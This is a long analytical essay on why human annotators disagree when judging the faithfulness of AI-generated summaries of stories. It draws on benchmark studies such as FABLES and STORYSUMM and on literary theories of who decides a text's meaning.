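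The reader has a point if the summary means that Forest actually tries to face what he did. But if it means only that he feels he ought to, his lack of effort doesn't refute it, because people can be torn over something they never do, such as confessing. According to another summary, Iris learns the full story of his service to the enemy god once they are home. If Forest is the one who tells her, a second reader might count that as confronting his past. And because the first reader agreed that Forest wants to protect Iris, "partial support" would also have been a reasonable label.

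The second claim concerns *Yellowface*, a novel about a writer who publishes as Juniper Song and steals a manuscript by her more successful friend, Athena Liu. According to one summary, meeting Athena at a literary event made Juniper feel admiration, intimidation and self-doubt. The reader rejected this because no part of the book shows that Juniper admires Athena. In about a fifth of the explanations, as in this one, the objection was that the book doesn't support the claim rather than that it contradicts it.

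This should be easier to settle than the claim about Forest, since one passage in which Juniper admires Athena would prove the reader wrong. But readers could disagree about whether a passage shows admiration. Juniper, who narrates the story, envies Athena, and envying someone's talent requires thinking rather highly of it. Some readers would call that admiration, while others would keep the word for something warmer. They might agree on everything Juniper feels and still label the claim differently. The reader also objected to only one of the three feelings, so the label depends partly on how many feelings the claim lists.

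### When only one person has read the book

Kim and colleagues tested agreement between readers on only a small part of the data. A second person, who had read two of the books, labeled 115 of the same claims. The two readers disagreed on 10 of them (91.3% agreement, kappa 0.62). Two people who assigned labels at random, in the same proportions, would have disagreed on about 26.

This agreement is respectable for such long books, but the 115 claims cover both plot facts and motives, and readers who agree on nearly all the facts could still disagree on many of the motives. The sample is also less than 4% of the dataset.

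In the other 24 books, each claim has only one label, so no one can tell where a second reader would have disagreed or distinguish a disputed motive from a settled fact. If disagreement were as common there as in the two books, a second reader would have given a different label to about 275 of the 3,158 claims, more than the 247 that the original readers called unfaithful. This estimate rests on only two books, but it suggests that disagreement could be about as common as the errors the study was meant to count.

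The researchers had good reasons for using one reader. A second reading would have cost $200 to $250 per book and taken about ten hours, and they would have had to find someone else who had read the same new novel.

They also checked whether readers were consistent with themselves. For five books, they compared the first and last summaries that a reader labelled and found 46 claims in the first that had an equivalent in the last. In all 46 cases, the reader had given both claims the same label. In one pair, both claims were that Aurora, a character in *Wildfire*, suffers from her father's lack of interest in her.

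This is good evidence that the readers weren't labelling carelessly, but it doesn't show that another reader would agree with them. One reader may think that Aurora suffers and another that she has stopped caring, and each will apply that interpretation consistently to every summary.

### Choosing a motive from a list

Two datasets from 2026 used three annotators for every item, and their results could hardly be more different.

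Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 short scenes for *CEI*, each ending with an indirect remark, such as sarcasm or a sudden change of subject. Three students from a group of fifteen read each scene and chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. All three chose the same emotion in only 14% of the scenes, and in 31% they chose three different ones. Kappa was 0.21 overall. It was highest for sarcasm, at 0.25, and only 0.06 for speakers avoiding a subject.

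In one scene, someone whose sibling keeps skipping their turn to cook says, "I can make dinner again, don't worry about me." One student chose sadness, one surprise and one joy, perhaps because the cheerfulness sounded sarcastic. Another annotator then ruled for sadness, citing the resentment that builds up in the scene. Resentment itself, which may well be the best answer, wasn't one of the options.

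Chun and colleagues argue that the disagreement is mostly genuine, because indirect remarks allow several valid readings. One piece of evidence is that in 38 of the 94 three-way splits, the students still agreed on whether the feeling was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because most ratings in the dataset were unpleasant, so three ratings would often match by chance. The students also had no practice round with feedback and spent about a minute on each scene. An overview they received referred to the listener's emotion, although in the detailed instructions they were told to rate the speaker's. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from inexperience or confusion about the task.

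MultivationBench, which contains the story about Debbie, has 4,023 actions from 1,000 illustrated stories. Its annotators chose one or more motives from two lists from psychology: eight needs based on Abraham Maslow's work, such as safety and belonging, and Steven Reiss's 16 desires, such as status and curiosity. Some questions gave the general definitions as options, and others gave motives that AI models had written to fit the scene. Kappa was about 0.80 for Maslow's needs and 0.75 for Reiss's desires.

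The students in CEI also chose from a closed list, so the list can't fully explain this high agreement. The MultivationBench annotators had much more preparation. A researcher with a background in psychology taught them the categories, and they then labelled 100 items and received detailed feedback on their typical errors before labelling the rest. The material also differed. For CEI, Chun and colleagues wrote scenes in which the words would be misleading, whereas for MultivationBench, Chung and colleagues removed actions whose motives had little basis in the pictures and the story.

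Some of the agreement probably reflects what is in the stories. If annotators wrote freely, one might write that Debbie misses her children and another that she feels lonely without her family. These answers look different, but both belong under "love and belonging", so the list shows that the two annotators more or less agree.

A list of options can also make people seem to agree when they don't. Debbie first reaches for her phone just after the man she was talking to starts looking at his. Many people would guess that she does it so as not to look abandoned, but the four options are that she wants to check it quickly and get back to her meal, satisfy her curiosity, make sure nothing urgent has happened, or answer messages that fit her personal goals. People who think she is trying not to look abandoned have to choose whichever option seems closest. If they all choose curiosity, the data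 will show agreement on a motive that none of them would have suggested.

The feedback may have had a similar effect. An annotator who hears that an answer was a typical error will probably give later answers that are closer to everyone else's, even if the first answer was defensible. Chung and colleagues had a separate group of three graduate students answer the same questions. Their majority answer exactly matched the official one between 61% and 79% of the time, depending on the type of question. These percentages aren't directly comparable with kappa, and an exact match is a strict test when more than one motive can be correct. Still, if the stories alone determined the answers, we would expect a new group to match the official answers more often.

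Neither dataset can separate these effects. Separating them would take an experiment in which comparable groups read the same stories, with or without a list and with or without feedback.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Social Story Frames*, Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) had a language model write inferences that readers might draw from a social media story, with up to three of each kind, including explanations of why something happened. People rated the inferences one at a time. They judged the inference plausible in at least 94% of ratings, and somewhat or very likely in at least 78%. The raters didn't see the alternatives or have to choose the best explanation. The explanations for a story may also have been compatible with each other, so the result doesn't show that readers accept rival motives equally.

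Someone who grades a summary usually works more like these raters than like the annotators of MultivationBench, because the grader sees only the motive given in the summary and has to decide whether the story supports it. Two people could pick the same motive for Marta from a list of four and still disagree about whether a summary may state it as fact.

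## Claims about theme, and who may settle them

Two readers can agree about why Marta hid her brother's letters and still disagree about what her story is about. One might say it is about the guilt of neglecting your family, the other that it is about how families avoid talking to each other. These are thematic claims, which say what a work is about, means or conveys as a whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* calls this global meaning and contrasts it with the local meaning of a part. For example, whether the last scene of *Inception* is real or a dream is a question of local meaning, while what Franz Kafka's *Metamorphosis* is about is a question of global meaning.

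A claim about a motive usually concerns one action, and different explanations of that action compete. Marta can't have hidden the letters both because she hadn't read them and because she had read all nine and hated them. But the two claims about the theme of her story can both be true, since a story can have several themes. The readers who make them probably agree that Marta has neglected her brother and gives her mother an evasive answer. They disagree about which of these matters more, and the five sentences give no basis for ranking them.

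The stronger a thematic claim is, the harder it is to support. An annotator can safely say that almost any story with a family in it "touches on family." Saying that a story is "fundamentally about guilt" isn't safe, even though the annotator might find the same evidence for it.

### No passage to quote

Several FABLES readers told Kim and colleagues that finding quotations was hardest for broad claims. One reader, judging the claim that a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism", knew right away whether it was true but had trouble finding a quotation that proved it, because the themes were mostly implicit. Another could have used 20 or 30 quotations for some claims. A third wrote that "an accurate citation would be the whole book" for claims about style and intent.

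A reader can reasonably know the answer without having a quotation for it, just as people who have lived in a city know whether it is noisy but couldn't name the noise that proves it. If a second reader disagrees about colonialism, though, the first can only tell them to read the book again, because that claim, unlike the claim that Juniper admires Athena, doesn't depend on any single passage. Kim and colleagues say that citing the entire book as evidence would be "trivial", and it wouldn't help anyone check the label.

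Thematic claims can still be plainly wrong. One reader complained that a summary kept returning to themes of the digital age, although the book didn't cover them and wasn't set in a modern world. Kim and colleagues traced the mistake to the last pages of the file, which listed the author's social media accounts. Some other claims about a whole book are also easy to check. For example, a reader rejected a claim that a novel's narrative was non-linear, pointing out that it was largely linear.

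### Five answers to the question of who is right

When two readers disagree about a theme and no passage decides between them, someone has to have the authority to settle it. Critics and philosophers have argued since at least the 1940s about who that should be. Their theories weren't meant as advice on hiring annotators, but each of them implies some:

| What makes an interpretation correct | Who should label the claim |
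|---|---|
| The author meant it. | The author |
| The words support it, given the conventions of language and literature. | Any careful reader who has the text but not the author's letters |
| An informed audience would conclude that the author meant it. | A reader who knows the genre, the period and the public facts about the author |
| A community of readers reads the text that way. | A member of that community |
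| It is one of several readings that bring out something valuable in the work. | Several readers, each of whom may defend a different reading |

The literary theorist E. D. Hirsch is the best-known defender of the author's meaning as the standard for interpretation. In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), as quoted in the online journal Public Discourse, he argues that a text must represent somebody's meaning, "if not the author's, then the critic's". In *The Aims of Interpretation*, he admits that readers can construe many different meanings from the same words and that nothing in a text forces them to look for the author's. He considers whether to look for it an ethical choice. But he thinks the author's meaning is the only practical standard if interpretation is to produce knowledge, because it stays the same while readers change. He uses "significance" for what a text comes to mean in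 relation to something else, such as a later period. A reader who sees a Victorian novel as a commentary about the internet has found significance in this sense.

But authors can fail to write what they intended. A writer may intend a story about forgiveness and produce one in which nobody forgives anyone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hirsch's view implies that a work is meaningless if the author's intention fits none of the meanings that the words can bear. That is hard to accept about a story that people have read and enjoyed. Moderate intentionalists therefore let the intention decide only if it is compatible with the work, and otherwise rely on convention and context. Compatibility has to mean more than not being contradicted by the text. If Agatha Christie had announced that Hercule Poirot was a Martian in disguise, nothing in the novels would have contradicted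 her. Moderates therefore also require an intention to fit well with the rest of the work. Holloway (2025), in *A Defense of “Extreme” Intentionalism*, still argues that an author's intentions are both necessary and sufficient to fix what a literary work means.

Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946), in *The Intentional Fallacy*, thought that critics shouldn't consult the author. They argued that a successful poem shows what the poet was trying to do, and that if the poet failed, evidence of the intention has to come from outside the poem, so it isn't evidence about the poem. They imagine a critic who wonders whether the mermaids in T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock" allude to a line by John Donne. Eliot was alive in 1946, so the critic could have written to ask him, but Wimsatt and Beardsley say his answer would have nothing to do with the poem.

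Wimsatt and Beardsley also show how a critic can settle such a question from the text alone. In one poem Donne says that the "moving of th'earth" brings harms and fears. A critic who knew about Donne's interest in astronomy took this to mean the earth's motion around the sun. They reply that he must mean an earthquake, because the earth's orbit is smooth and because people in the poem reckon what the movement "did and meant", as they would after an event had ended. An annotator does something similar when quoting evidence for a label.

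Irony is harder to explain without appealing to the author's intention. When Daniel Defoe published *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, many people took it for a sincere attack on the Dissenters, Protestants who had left the Church of England. If only Defoe's intention makes the pamphlet ironic, an annotator who has only the text may reject a correct summary of it. Beardsley replied that a text isn't ironic unless its readers have some chance of noticing the irony. Hirsch also doubted that words and conventions alone would lead to a single meaning. Beardsley thought that looking for the most coherent reading would usually settle on one. That seems optimistic for themes, since the story about Marta is equally coherent whichever theme is treated as the main one.

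The philosopher Jerrold Levinson proposed a compromise in which a work means whatever a suitable audience would most reasonably suppose its author intended, given the public facts about both. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* suggests that poor people in Ireland sell their children as food. Readers who know something about Swift and Irish poverty will conclude, without his diary, that he was attacking the callousness of the rich. But if another author's diary showed that everyone's best guess was wrong, it would seem odd to keep the guess. Levinson answers that the guess was only meant to settle what the work means, even if the author had something else in mind.

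This suits the grading of summaries quite well, because a model that summarises a story has no access to the author's intentions either. Someone still has to decide which readers are informed enough. The readers in FABLES, for example, may have known a lot about fantasy romance but nothing about the author.

Stanley Fish let readers decide what a text means. Goldman (1998), in *Artistic interpretation*, summarizes Fish's *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980) as arguing that communities of critics produce texts, "which do not exist without them". On this view, a summary can be faithful only to the text as some community reads it, not to the text as it is before anyone interprets it. If romance readers say that a novel is about trust and literary scholars say that it is about money, both groups can be right, and the researcher has to decide which group to hire as graders.

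Two objections to this kind of view come from critics who agree on little else. Wimsatt and Beardsley, in *The Affective Fallacy*, warned that a critic who starts from a poem's effects on its readers will end in "impressionism and relativism". But they were writing about psychological effects, and a community's shared way of reading is more than one person's reaction. Hirsch's objection is that people who deny that correct interpretation is possible still rely on it. One such theorist told him that he had interpreted the theorist's writings incorrectly. A defender of Fish could answer that the two men belonged to the same community of scholars, which has rules about misreading. That answer implies that the community as a whole can't misread anything, so if annotators represent their community, their majority label is correct by definition.

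These disputes are about whom to ask, which is a separate question from whether there is only one right answer. Hirsch and Beardsley both generally expected only one. In *Objective Interpretation* (1960), Hirsch grants that every interpretation leaves something out but says it can still get the emphasis right. By that standard, two summaries that give Marta's story different main themes can't both be correct.

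Pluralists think a work can have more than one acceptable interpretation. Kafka's *Metamorphosis* has produced many rewarding interpretations, and it would be hard to prove that one of them is best. Goldman (2021), in *Artistic interpretation*, suggests that competing interpretations prioritize different artistic values, and that choosing among these values is a matter of taste rather than truth. This plausibly describes the two readers of Marta's story if they disagree only about what matters most.

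The usual objection to pluralism is that it accepts too many readings. Many people consider Ed Wood's *Plan 9 from Outer Space* the worst film ever made, but read as a postmodern satire it would be a classic. Pluralists who take history into account reply that Wood couldn't have made a postmodern satire, because the ideas weren't available at the time. This reply rules out anachronistic readings, but an annotator who accepts every reading that someone could defend will still reject very few thematic claims.

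Suppose the author of Marta's story wrote in a private letter that it is about emigration, and a model's summary makes the same claim. The author would accept it. Wimsatt and Beardsley's careful reader would look for emigration in the passage, find nine letters from Reykjavik and a brother whose car stops outside, and probably reject the claim. Levinson's reader would ignore the private letter and might agree. People who study the literature of migration might find the claim obvious, and a pluralist could accept it alongside the claim about guilt.

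### Asking the author

Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Subtext*, did ask the authors. Nine writers graded summaries of their own short stories. Eight of them had a writing degree and seven had published before, but none of the 25 stories they submitted had appeared online, so the models couldn't have seen them, or anyone's analysis of them, in training. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarised the stories and had instructions to include some analysis. (Claude refused to summarise two of them, one about a shooting and one that involved sex and robbery.)

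The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 for coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis. A summary earned the top mark for analysis if it touched on some of the themes, feelings or interpretation "that you hoped to communicate as the writer". GPT-4 received that mark for 56% of its summaries, Claude for 43% and Llama for 20%. These models date from 2023, so the percentages don't show how well current models interpret fiction, but the study is still useful for seeing what happens when authors are the judges.

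An author can answer questions that other readers could argue about. In one story, the narrator is on a summit and says, "The cold settled into me." A summary said that the narrator decided to stay there, but the writer had meant that the narrator died, so the summary was wrong. The writers could also confirm that ten of the stories had unreliable narrators. They took five to ten minutes to review the summaries of a story, while the researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes to read a story and review its summaries.

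To get the top mark for analysis, however, a summary only had to touch on some of what the writer had hoped to convey. Seven of the writers also marked individual errors. They found 104 interpretations that the story didn't support, 70 of them in Llama's summaries. They marked the same number of errors in total under faithfulness. Even summaries with the top mark for analysis had an average of 1.2 unsupported interpretations, so the 56% for GPT-4 is not the share of summaries whose interpretations were correct.

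Using authors as judges also assumes that their stories convey what they intended. One writer's comment suggests that they don't always. The writer was glad to read a summary because it exposed weaknesses in the story, including minor characters who were "more flat than I want". A summary that calls such a character flat is accurate about the story but not about what the writer intended. Subbiah and colleagues asked about the story's details under faithfulness and about the writer's hopes in the top mark for analysis.

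Another writer praised a summary for analysis "that even I—the writer—hadn't done". They can't have hoped to communicate an analysis that had never occurred to them, so someone judging strictly by the writer's intentions would not have given credit for it. This writer was evidently judging as a reader. Wimsatt and Beardsley quote a similar observation from Socrates, who asked poets to explain their own work and decided that almost anyone else present could have explained it better.

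Each story had only one judge, and four of the writers supplied 20 of the 25 stories, so the results depend heavily on how strict those four were. A second judge could have helped to measure this, but if the author is right by definition, any disagreement is the second judge's mistake, and agreement adds no evidence that the author's label is correct. The method also works only for living authors who are willing to take part, so to use it for FABLES, Kim and colleagues would have had to recruit the novelists.

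Subbiah and colleagues also had GPT-4 and Claude judge the summaries. The models got the same questions as the writers, so each had to decide whether a summary conveyed what "you" had hoped to communicate as the writer. Claude gave 85% of the summaries the top mark for analysis, while the writers gave it to 39%. The correlation with the writers' ratings was 0.21 for GPT-4 and 0.02 for Claude, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the disagreement came from Claude's general leniency, since it rarely rated anything below 3. But even a very good reader who hadn't written the story could only have guessed at the writer's intention, as Levinson's audience does.

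### Leaving themes out

An easier solution is to avoid grading thematic claims. For the benchmark *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) asked annotators whether the information in a summary was consistent with the story, and told them to ignore "commentary", meaning sentences that interpret the story to find themes instead of just giving the plot. Their example is the claim that a story reflects the enduring bonds of friendship.

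Three annotators then labelled every sentence of 96 summaries, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.85, well above the 0.62 in FABLES. Leaving out the themes may have helped, but it can't be the only reason for the higher agreement. The stories averaged fewer than 800 words, and other protocols that the researchers tried on the same summaries produced much lower agreement.

Thematic claims can also disappear at other stages. The FACTS suite avoids prompts about an author's intent in order to exclude such claims from the start. In FABLES, a check of 371 summary sentences found that GPT-4 had skipped about 14 when extracting claims. Most were generic remarks, such as that the narrative unfolds with "intrigue, danger, and treacherous encounters". Losing that sentence matters little, but it meant that no annotator judged whether it was true.

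Once claims about theme are excluded, the score measures how well a summary reports events and characters, but not whether it gets the story's meaning right. In one STORYSUMM story, someone visits the grave of their mother, who was cruel in life, and hears her voice, still scolding. ChatGPT's summary ended with the protagonist "feeling comforted by their mother's voice", which counts as an error because it misstates a character's feelings. If the summary had instead included the claim that the story celebrates a love that outlasts death, the mistake would have been the same, but the annotators would have ignored it as commentary.

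A summary could therefore get every event right, present a story about a cruel mother as a tribute to motherhood, and still count as fully faithful. A model that interprets stories badly would score as well as one that doesn't interpret them at all. Training a model to improve this score would not penalize it for inventing themes.

The exclusion also requires annotators to decide what counts as commentary. "He learns that his friends matter more than money" could describe the plot or state a theme. Two annotators who agree about the story may treat this sentence differently, and the one who thinks it is commentary will not check it.

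None of this is a problem for someone who only wants to know whether a summary has the plot right, as long as the score comes with an explanation of what it leaves out. Reading Subtext scored analysis separately, which works better for everyone else because readers who distrust those ratings can ignore them and still use the others.

### Several arguments and one label

People also disagree about themes in plain, literal texts. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP, the federal benefit that helps people on low incomes buy food. Officials have to read such comments before finalizing a rule, and agencies have started using language models to sort them.

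Four models read every comment and decided whether it supported the rule and what its main argument was. When they could describe the argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments, though some of the differences may have been matters of vocabulary. Najera and colleagues then gave them a list of 17 categories that nutrition researchers had drawn up from a sample of the same comments. The results were:

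| How the four models labelled a comment, using the experts' list | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| All chose the same theme | 29.9% |
| They split between two themes | 49.0% |
| They chose three or four different themes | 12.4% |
| They disagreed about whether the comment supported the rule | 8.7% |

For 61% of the comments, the models agreed on which side the writer took but not on the main argument. Najera and colleagues conclude that more than half of the comments still had "multiple reasonable framings" even with the experts' list. They also argue that the list suppressed the deeper disagreements without resolving them. A closed list can do this, as it could with Debbie's motives for reaching for her phone. If the experts had chosen different categories, the models might have disagreed about different comments.

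In one comment, a convenience store worker opposes the rule because the shop also has to serve customers who don't receive benefits, and because stocking a fixed number of perishable items would mean throwing food away. Asked to name the main argument in their own words, GPT-5.4 called it a burden on small stores, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called it wasted inventory. The worker makes both points openly, so the disagreement doesn't come from hidden intentions or an unreliable narrator. The form allowed only one main argument, so each model had to choose. If they could have listed both, they might have agreed completely.

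However, the study can't show that all the competing themes were reasonable, because the disagreement is between models, not careful human readers. The researchers tested the four models against their own labels for 150 comments. On whether the writer supported the rule, every model matched the labels at least 91% of the time. On themes, the best model matched them 70% of the time and the worst only 41%. Many of the splits must be due to model mistakes if the researchers' labels are correct, but if many comments have more than one reasonable theme, some of the answers marked wrong were defensible. Both are probably true to some extent, but the figures don't show how much each contributes.

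One human annotator labelled 40 of the comments without seeing the models' labels, then saw them and had a chance to revise. The annotator changed 21 labels, and nine of the new ones were framings that had not appeared in the first round. This suggests that seeing other interpretations can prompt a reader to think of new ones, although a single annotator is weak evidence.

It also produced a disagreement that seems to go beyond framing. A trainee dietitian in rural Wisconsin wrote that food insecurity was growing and that many families with SNAP benefits shopped at small local stores. Gemini labeled the argument "Improves participant nutrition", and the human annotator labeled it "Rule changes accelerate food insecurity". The first label seems to mean that the rule would help these families and the second that it would harm them, so at least one is probably a misreading of the letter. Najera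 and colleagues, however, present the second label as a framing that the models had missed.

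## Telling a different reading from a mistake

The two labels for the dietitian's letter show how easily a misreading can pass for an interpretation. A researcher can also mistake an interpretation for a misreading and correct a label that the annotator could have defended. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to know why the annotator chose the label.

### Five reasons for different labels

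Suppose two annotators grade claims about Marta, and one accepts what the other rejects. There are at least five possible reasons:

| Reason | Example | What should happen when they compare evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | One annotator rejects "Marta's brother sent nine letters" because she remembers six. | She finds the number in the text and withdraws her label. |
| Misunderstood instructions | One annotator rejects "Marta's mother phoned" because the text says "rang" and he thinks only exact wording counts. | He rereads the instructions and withdraws his label. |
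| Ambiguous claim | "Marta put the letters away." One annotator thinks this describes hiding them, the other thinks it means tidying up. | They find that they agree about Marta and that the claim is badly worded. |
| Ambiguous source | "Marta was ashamed." | Both quote the same lines and keep their labels. |
| Different thresholds for support | "Marta hasn't read the letters." Both think this is likely, but only one thinks that likely is enough. | They find that they agree about Marta and keep their labels anyway. |

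The two annotators read the story differently only in the case where the source is ambiguous. In the other cases, one of them has made a mistake, or they understand Marta the same way but disagree about a word or about the task.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates instructions too incomplete to determine a label from data that contain too little information, and treats labels that depend on the annotator's own values or beliefs as a further case. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) makes a similar division, using the example "Berlin decided". Without guidance, some annotators will label Berlin as a place and others as an organisation, though they all understand the sentence. Both papers treat the thing to be labelled as a single input. A grader of summaries has two texts, and it matters which one is ambiguous, because a vague summary is the model's fault, but the story's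 author may have intended its vagueness.

Researchers differ over how much disagreement to attribute to error. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes treating disagreement about textual inferences as a sign that several interpretations coexist. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), Kraus and Kroll accept that reasonable people will disagree on subjective tasks, but warn that people also make ordinary mistakes on them, so researchers can't assume that all labels are equally good.

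### Does the disagreement survive the evidence?

The last column of the table suggests showing each annotator the evidence behind the other's label, then letting both choose again. If one of them withdraws their label, it was probably an oversight. If both keep their labels, they may read the source differently, but they may also apply different thresholds or disagree about an ambiguous word. Continued disagreement is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for a claim to count as contested because of the source.

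For an experiment in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers do small online tasks for pay. Some judged whether product reviews were sarcastic, and others judged whether a sentence said that a particular person had lived or died in a particular place. The workers first labelled the texts alone and highlighted their evidence. Then the researchers put them in groups of three, each with one dissenter, to discuss the text in an online chat. Finally, each worker privately chose a label again or marked the case "irresolvable".

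The discussions did correct mistakes. The researchers had an answer key for some of the sentences about places, and workers' labels matched it better after discussion. Workers who only reread the text did not improve, and neither did workers who saw how the others had voted but couldn't talk to them. These two comparison groups were small, with about 25 people each. One worker said they realised on rereading a review that the whole thing was a joke.

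Groups were less likely to reach agreement through discussion when workers afterwards blamed contradictory evidence, a vague definition or the subjectivity of the case. When everyone in a group called the case subjective, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of what they were when nobody did. But the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called the case subjective because they had failed to convince anyone. Once the analysis accounted for these reasons, groups were no less likely to settle a dispute about sarcasm than one about places. Evidently, a subjective task can produce many disagreements that a second look will settle.

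Discussion can also end a disagreement for bad reasons. The workers could earn an extra 50 cents for each case the whole group answered correctly, which gave a lone dissenter a motive to give in. Groups settled on the majority's label only about half the time, so dissenters didn't simply follow the majority. But when workers said a case needed expertise they lacked, the groups that reached agreement were more likely to agree on the wrong answer.

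Another limitation of the test matters more for summaries. Two annotators use the test only when they disagree, so if both overlook the same error, they have no reason to compare evidence.

### Three groups of graders, one set of summaries

STORYSUMM, the benchmark whose annotators were told to ignore themes, shows how common shared oversights can be. Subbiah and colleagues had language models write 96 summaries, three for each of 32 short stories from two Reddit forums for amateur fiction.

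The researchers first compared two places to hire annotators. Four workers from Mechanical Turk and four from Upwork, a site for freelancers, labelled whole summaries as faithful or unfaithful. A summary passed if at least three of the four workers in a group labelled it faithful. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, the Upwork workers 64%, and the researchers themselves 45%. The 64% and 45% figures match the results for a subset of 33 summaries by older models. Across all 96 summaries, the researchers passed 55%.

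Subbiah and colleagues concluded that the Upwork workers were better at catching errors, and stopped using Mechanical Turk. A group that passes nearly every summary probably isn't reading closely, since some errors are plain. In one summary, a character trades a gold coin for 15 silver ones, but in the story he gets three. The percentages alone don't prove that the Upwork workers were better, though, because a group with a stricter threshold would also reject more summaries.

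They then applied three protocols to all 96 summaries:

| Protocol | Who judged | What they judged | Kappa | Summaries passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Three Upwork workers | Each sentence, with a written reason for every rejection | 0.85 | 63.5% |
| Expert | Three of the researchers | The whole summary | 0.27 | 55% |
| Hybrid | Three other Upwork workers | The whole summary, after reading a list of possible errors from GPT-4 | 0.23 | 32% |

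In the annotator protocol, a summary failed if at least two workers rejected the same sentence. In the expert protocol, three researchers discussed their labels until they agreed. Before the discussion, all three had given the same label to only 46% of the summaries, compared with the 25% expected from random labelling. Whole summaries are harder to grade than most single sentences because noticing or missing one detail can change the verdict, so the low agreement doesn't mean that the Upwork workers were better judges.

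The expert protocol failed 19 summaries that the workers had passed and passed 11 that they had failed, even though most researchers would have accepted the workers' labels as ground truth with a kappa of 0.85. The hybrid protocol failed another group of summaries that partly overlapped with both of these groups.

Subbiah and colleagues therefore merged the labels. They counted a summary as unfaithful if either the annotator or the expert protocol had found an error in it, which raised the number of unfaithful summaries from 35 to 54 and lowered the share of faithful ones from 63.5% to about 44%. They trusted the hybrid protocol less, so they manually checked the errors it had found and discarded those they considered illegitimate. Of the 65 summaries that the hybrid workers had marked unfaithful, 15 ended up as faithful. In six of the remaining 50, neither of the other protocols had found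 an error, so the total rose to 60 unfaithful summaries and the faithful share fell to 37.5%.

If the merged labels are right, the workers who agreed so well with each other found only 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. Some of the errors they missed are indisputable. In one story, a woman approaches a man who tells her that he has a husband, and the husband then says, "Get lost, Karen". The summary has the first man call her Karen, which only the hybrid workers noticed. The error is easy to overlook because the summary gets the rejection and the insult right but attributes both to the same man.

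Shared oversights also occur outside fiction. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety into categories. Two reviewers then checked all the labels and changed 120 of the 511 (23.5%) on which the annotators had agreed. One reviewer proposed each new label before the other checked it, so the reviewers' agreement isn't fully independent either.

Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who wanted to sort television programmes by how violent they were, and focused on getting their annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The annotators had followed rules that don't match what most viewers mean by violence, and probably hadn't overlooked anything.

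### Four kinds of ambiguous claim

So far, STORYSUMM seems to show that careful graders find more errors. A year later, Subbiah and colleagues returned to its 568 summary sentences in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, and their results made the data harder to interpret. Two of the researchers read the annotators' disagreements and explanations, then labelled every claim as objective (clearly right or clearly wrong) or subjective. Most of the claims that counted as unfaithful were also labelled subjective.

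They sorted the subjective claims into four types:

| Type | What the summary does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Uses a word that partly matches the story but can also mean something else | A dog that almost eats a squirrel has its "prey drive" activated. |
| Detail | Assumes a minor detail that the story doesn't give | The squirrel is "little" and "fluffy". |
| Causation | Skips a step in how something came about | Shelly "figures out" how to nurse the squirrel, though in the story a vet advises her. |
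| Explicit | States outright what the story only implies or leaves open | Aliens abduct someone, though the story mentions only strange figures. |

The squirrel examples come from a tiny story that the researchers wrote to show a model what subjective claims look like. They didn't assign the examples to types, so the match between examples and types is approximate.

The claim about aliens comes from a real STORYSUMM summary. According to Subbiah and colleagues, many people find it a reasonable assumption, while others correctly point out that the story never says who the figures are. Someone who rejects the claim may well believe that the figures are aliens and object only to a summary that says so. The disagreement is then mostly about how much support a claim needs. The claim about the spinning top in *Inception* is different because viewers who disagree about it may have drawn opposite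 conclusions about the ending.

Wording was the most common type and "explicit" the least common. Only the "explicit" type involves ambiguity that the story's writer intended. The others arise when a summariser paraphrases loosely. Subbiah and colleagues consider those always undesirable, whereas making something explicit may be acceptable in a summary that is supposed to interpret. They put a few claims in a fifth group, where the story was too confusing to tell what its writer had meant, and left these out of the analysis. In 2024 the researchers had already removed any stories too ambiguous for them to agree on. STORYSUMM is therefore much better evidence about careless paraphrase than about stories that support two readings.

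To test whether these ambiguities make annotators disagree, Subbiah and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rewrite claims from the summaries. It added an ambiguity to some objective claims and removed one from some subjective claims. Three annotators then labelled summaries that mixed the two kinds. All three agreed on 56% of the claims meant to be objective and on 27% of those meant to be subjective, barely more than the 25% we would expect from coin tosses.

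This is good evidence that the ambiguities cause disagreement, but weaker evidence that both labels are defensible. The prompts told Claude to make the subjective claims difficult to evaluate, and people also disagree about questions that are difficult but not ambiguous. The annotators also split on 44% of the claims meant to be objective, and Subbiah and colleagues attribute many of these splits to annotator error. If they are right, error must also explain some of the disagreement about the subjective claims.

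To test whether people write clearer summaries than models do, graduate students in computer science also summarised 15 of the stories, and three annotators labelled the 108 claims in these summaries. All three agreed on 76% of the human-written claims and 73% of the model-written ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So people, or at least computer science students, seem to write ambiguous claims about as often as the models did.

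The 73% is hard to reconcile with the kappa of 0.85 from 2024. With three annotators and at most three labels, a kappa that high requires full agreement on at least 85% of the sentences. The later figure probably comes from new labels. If so, agreement about the same summaries depends a good deal on who annotates them or how researchers ask the question.

### Did merging turn contested claims into errors?

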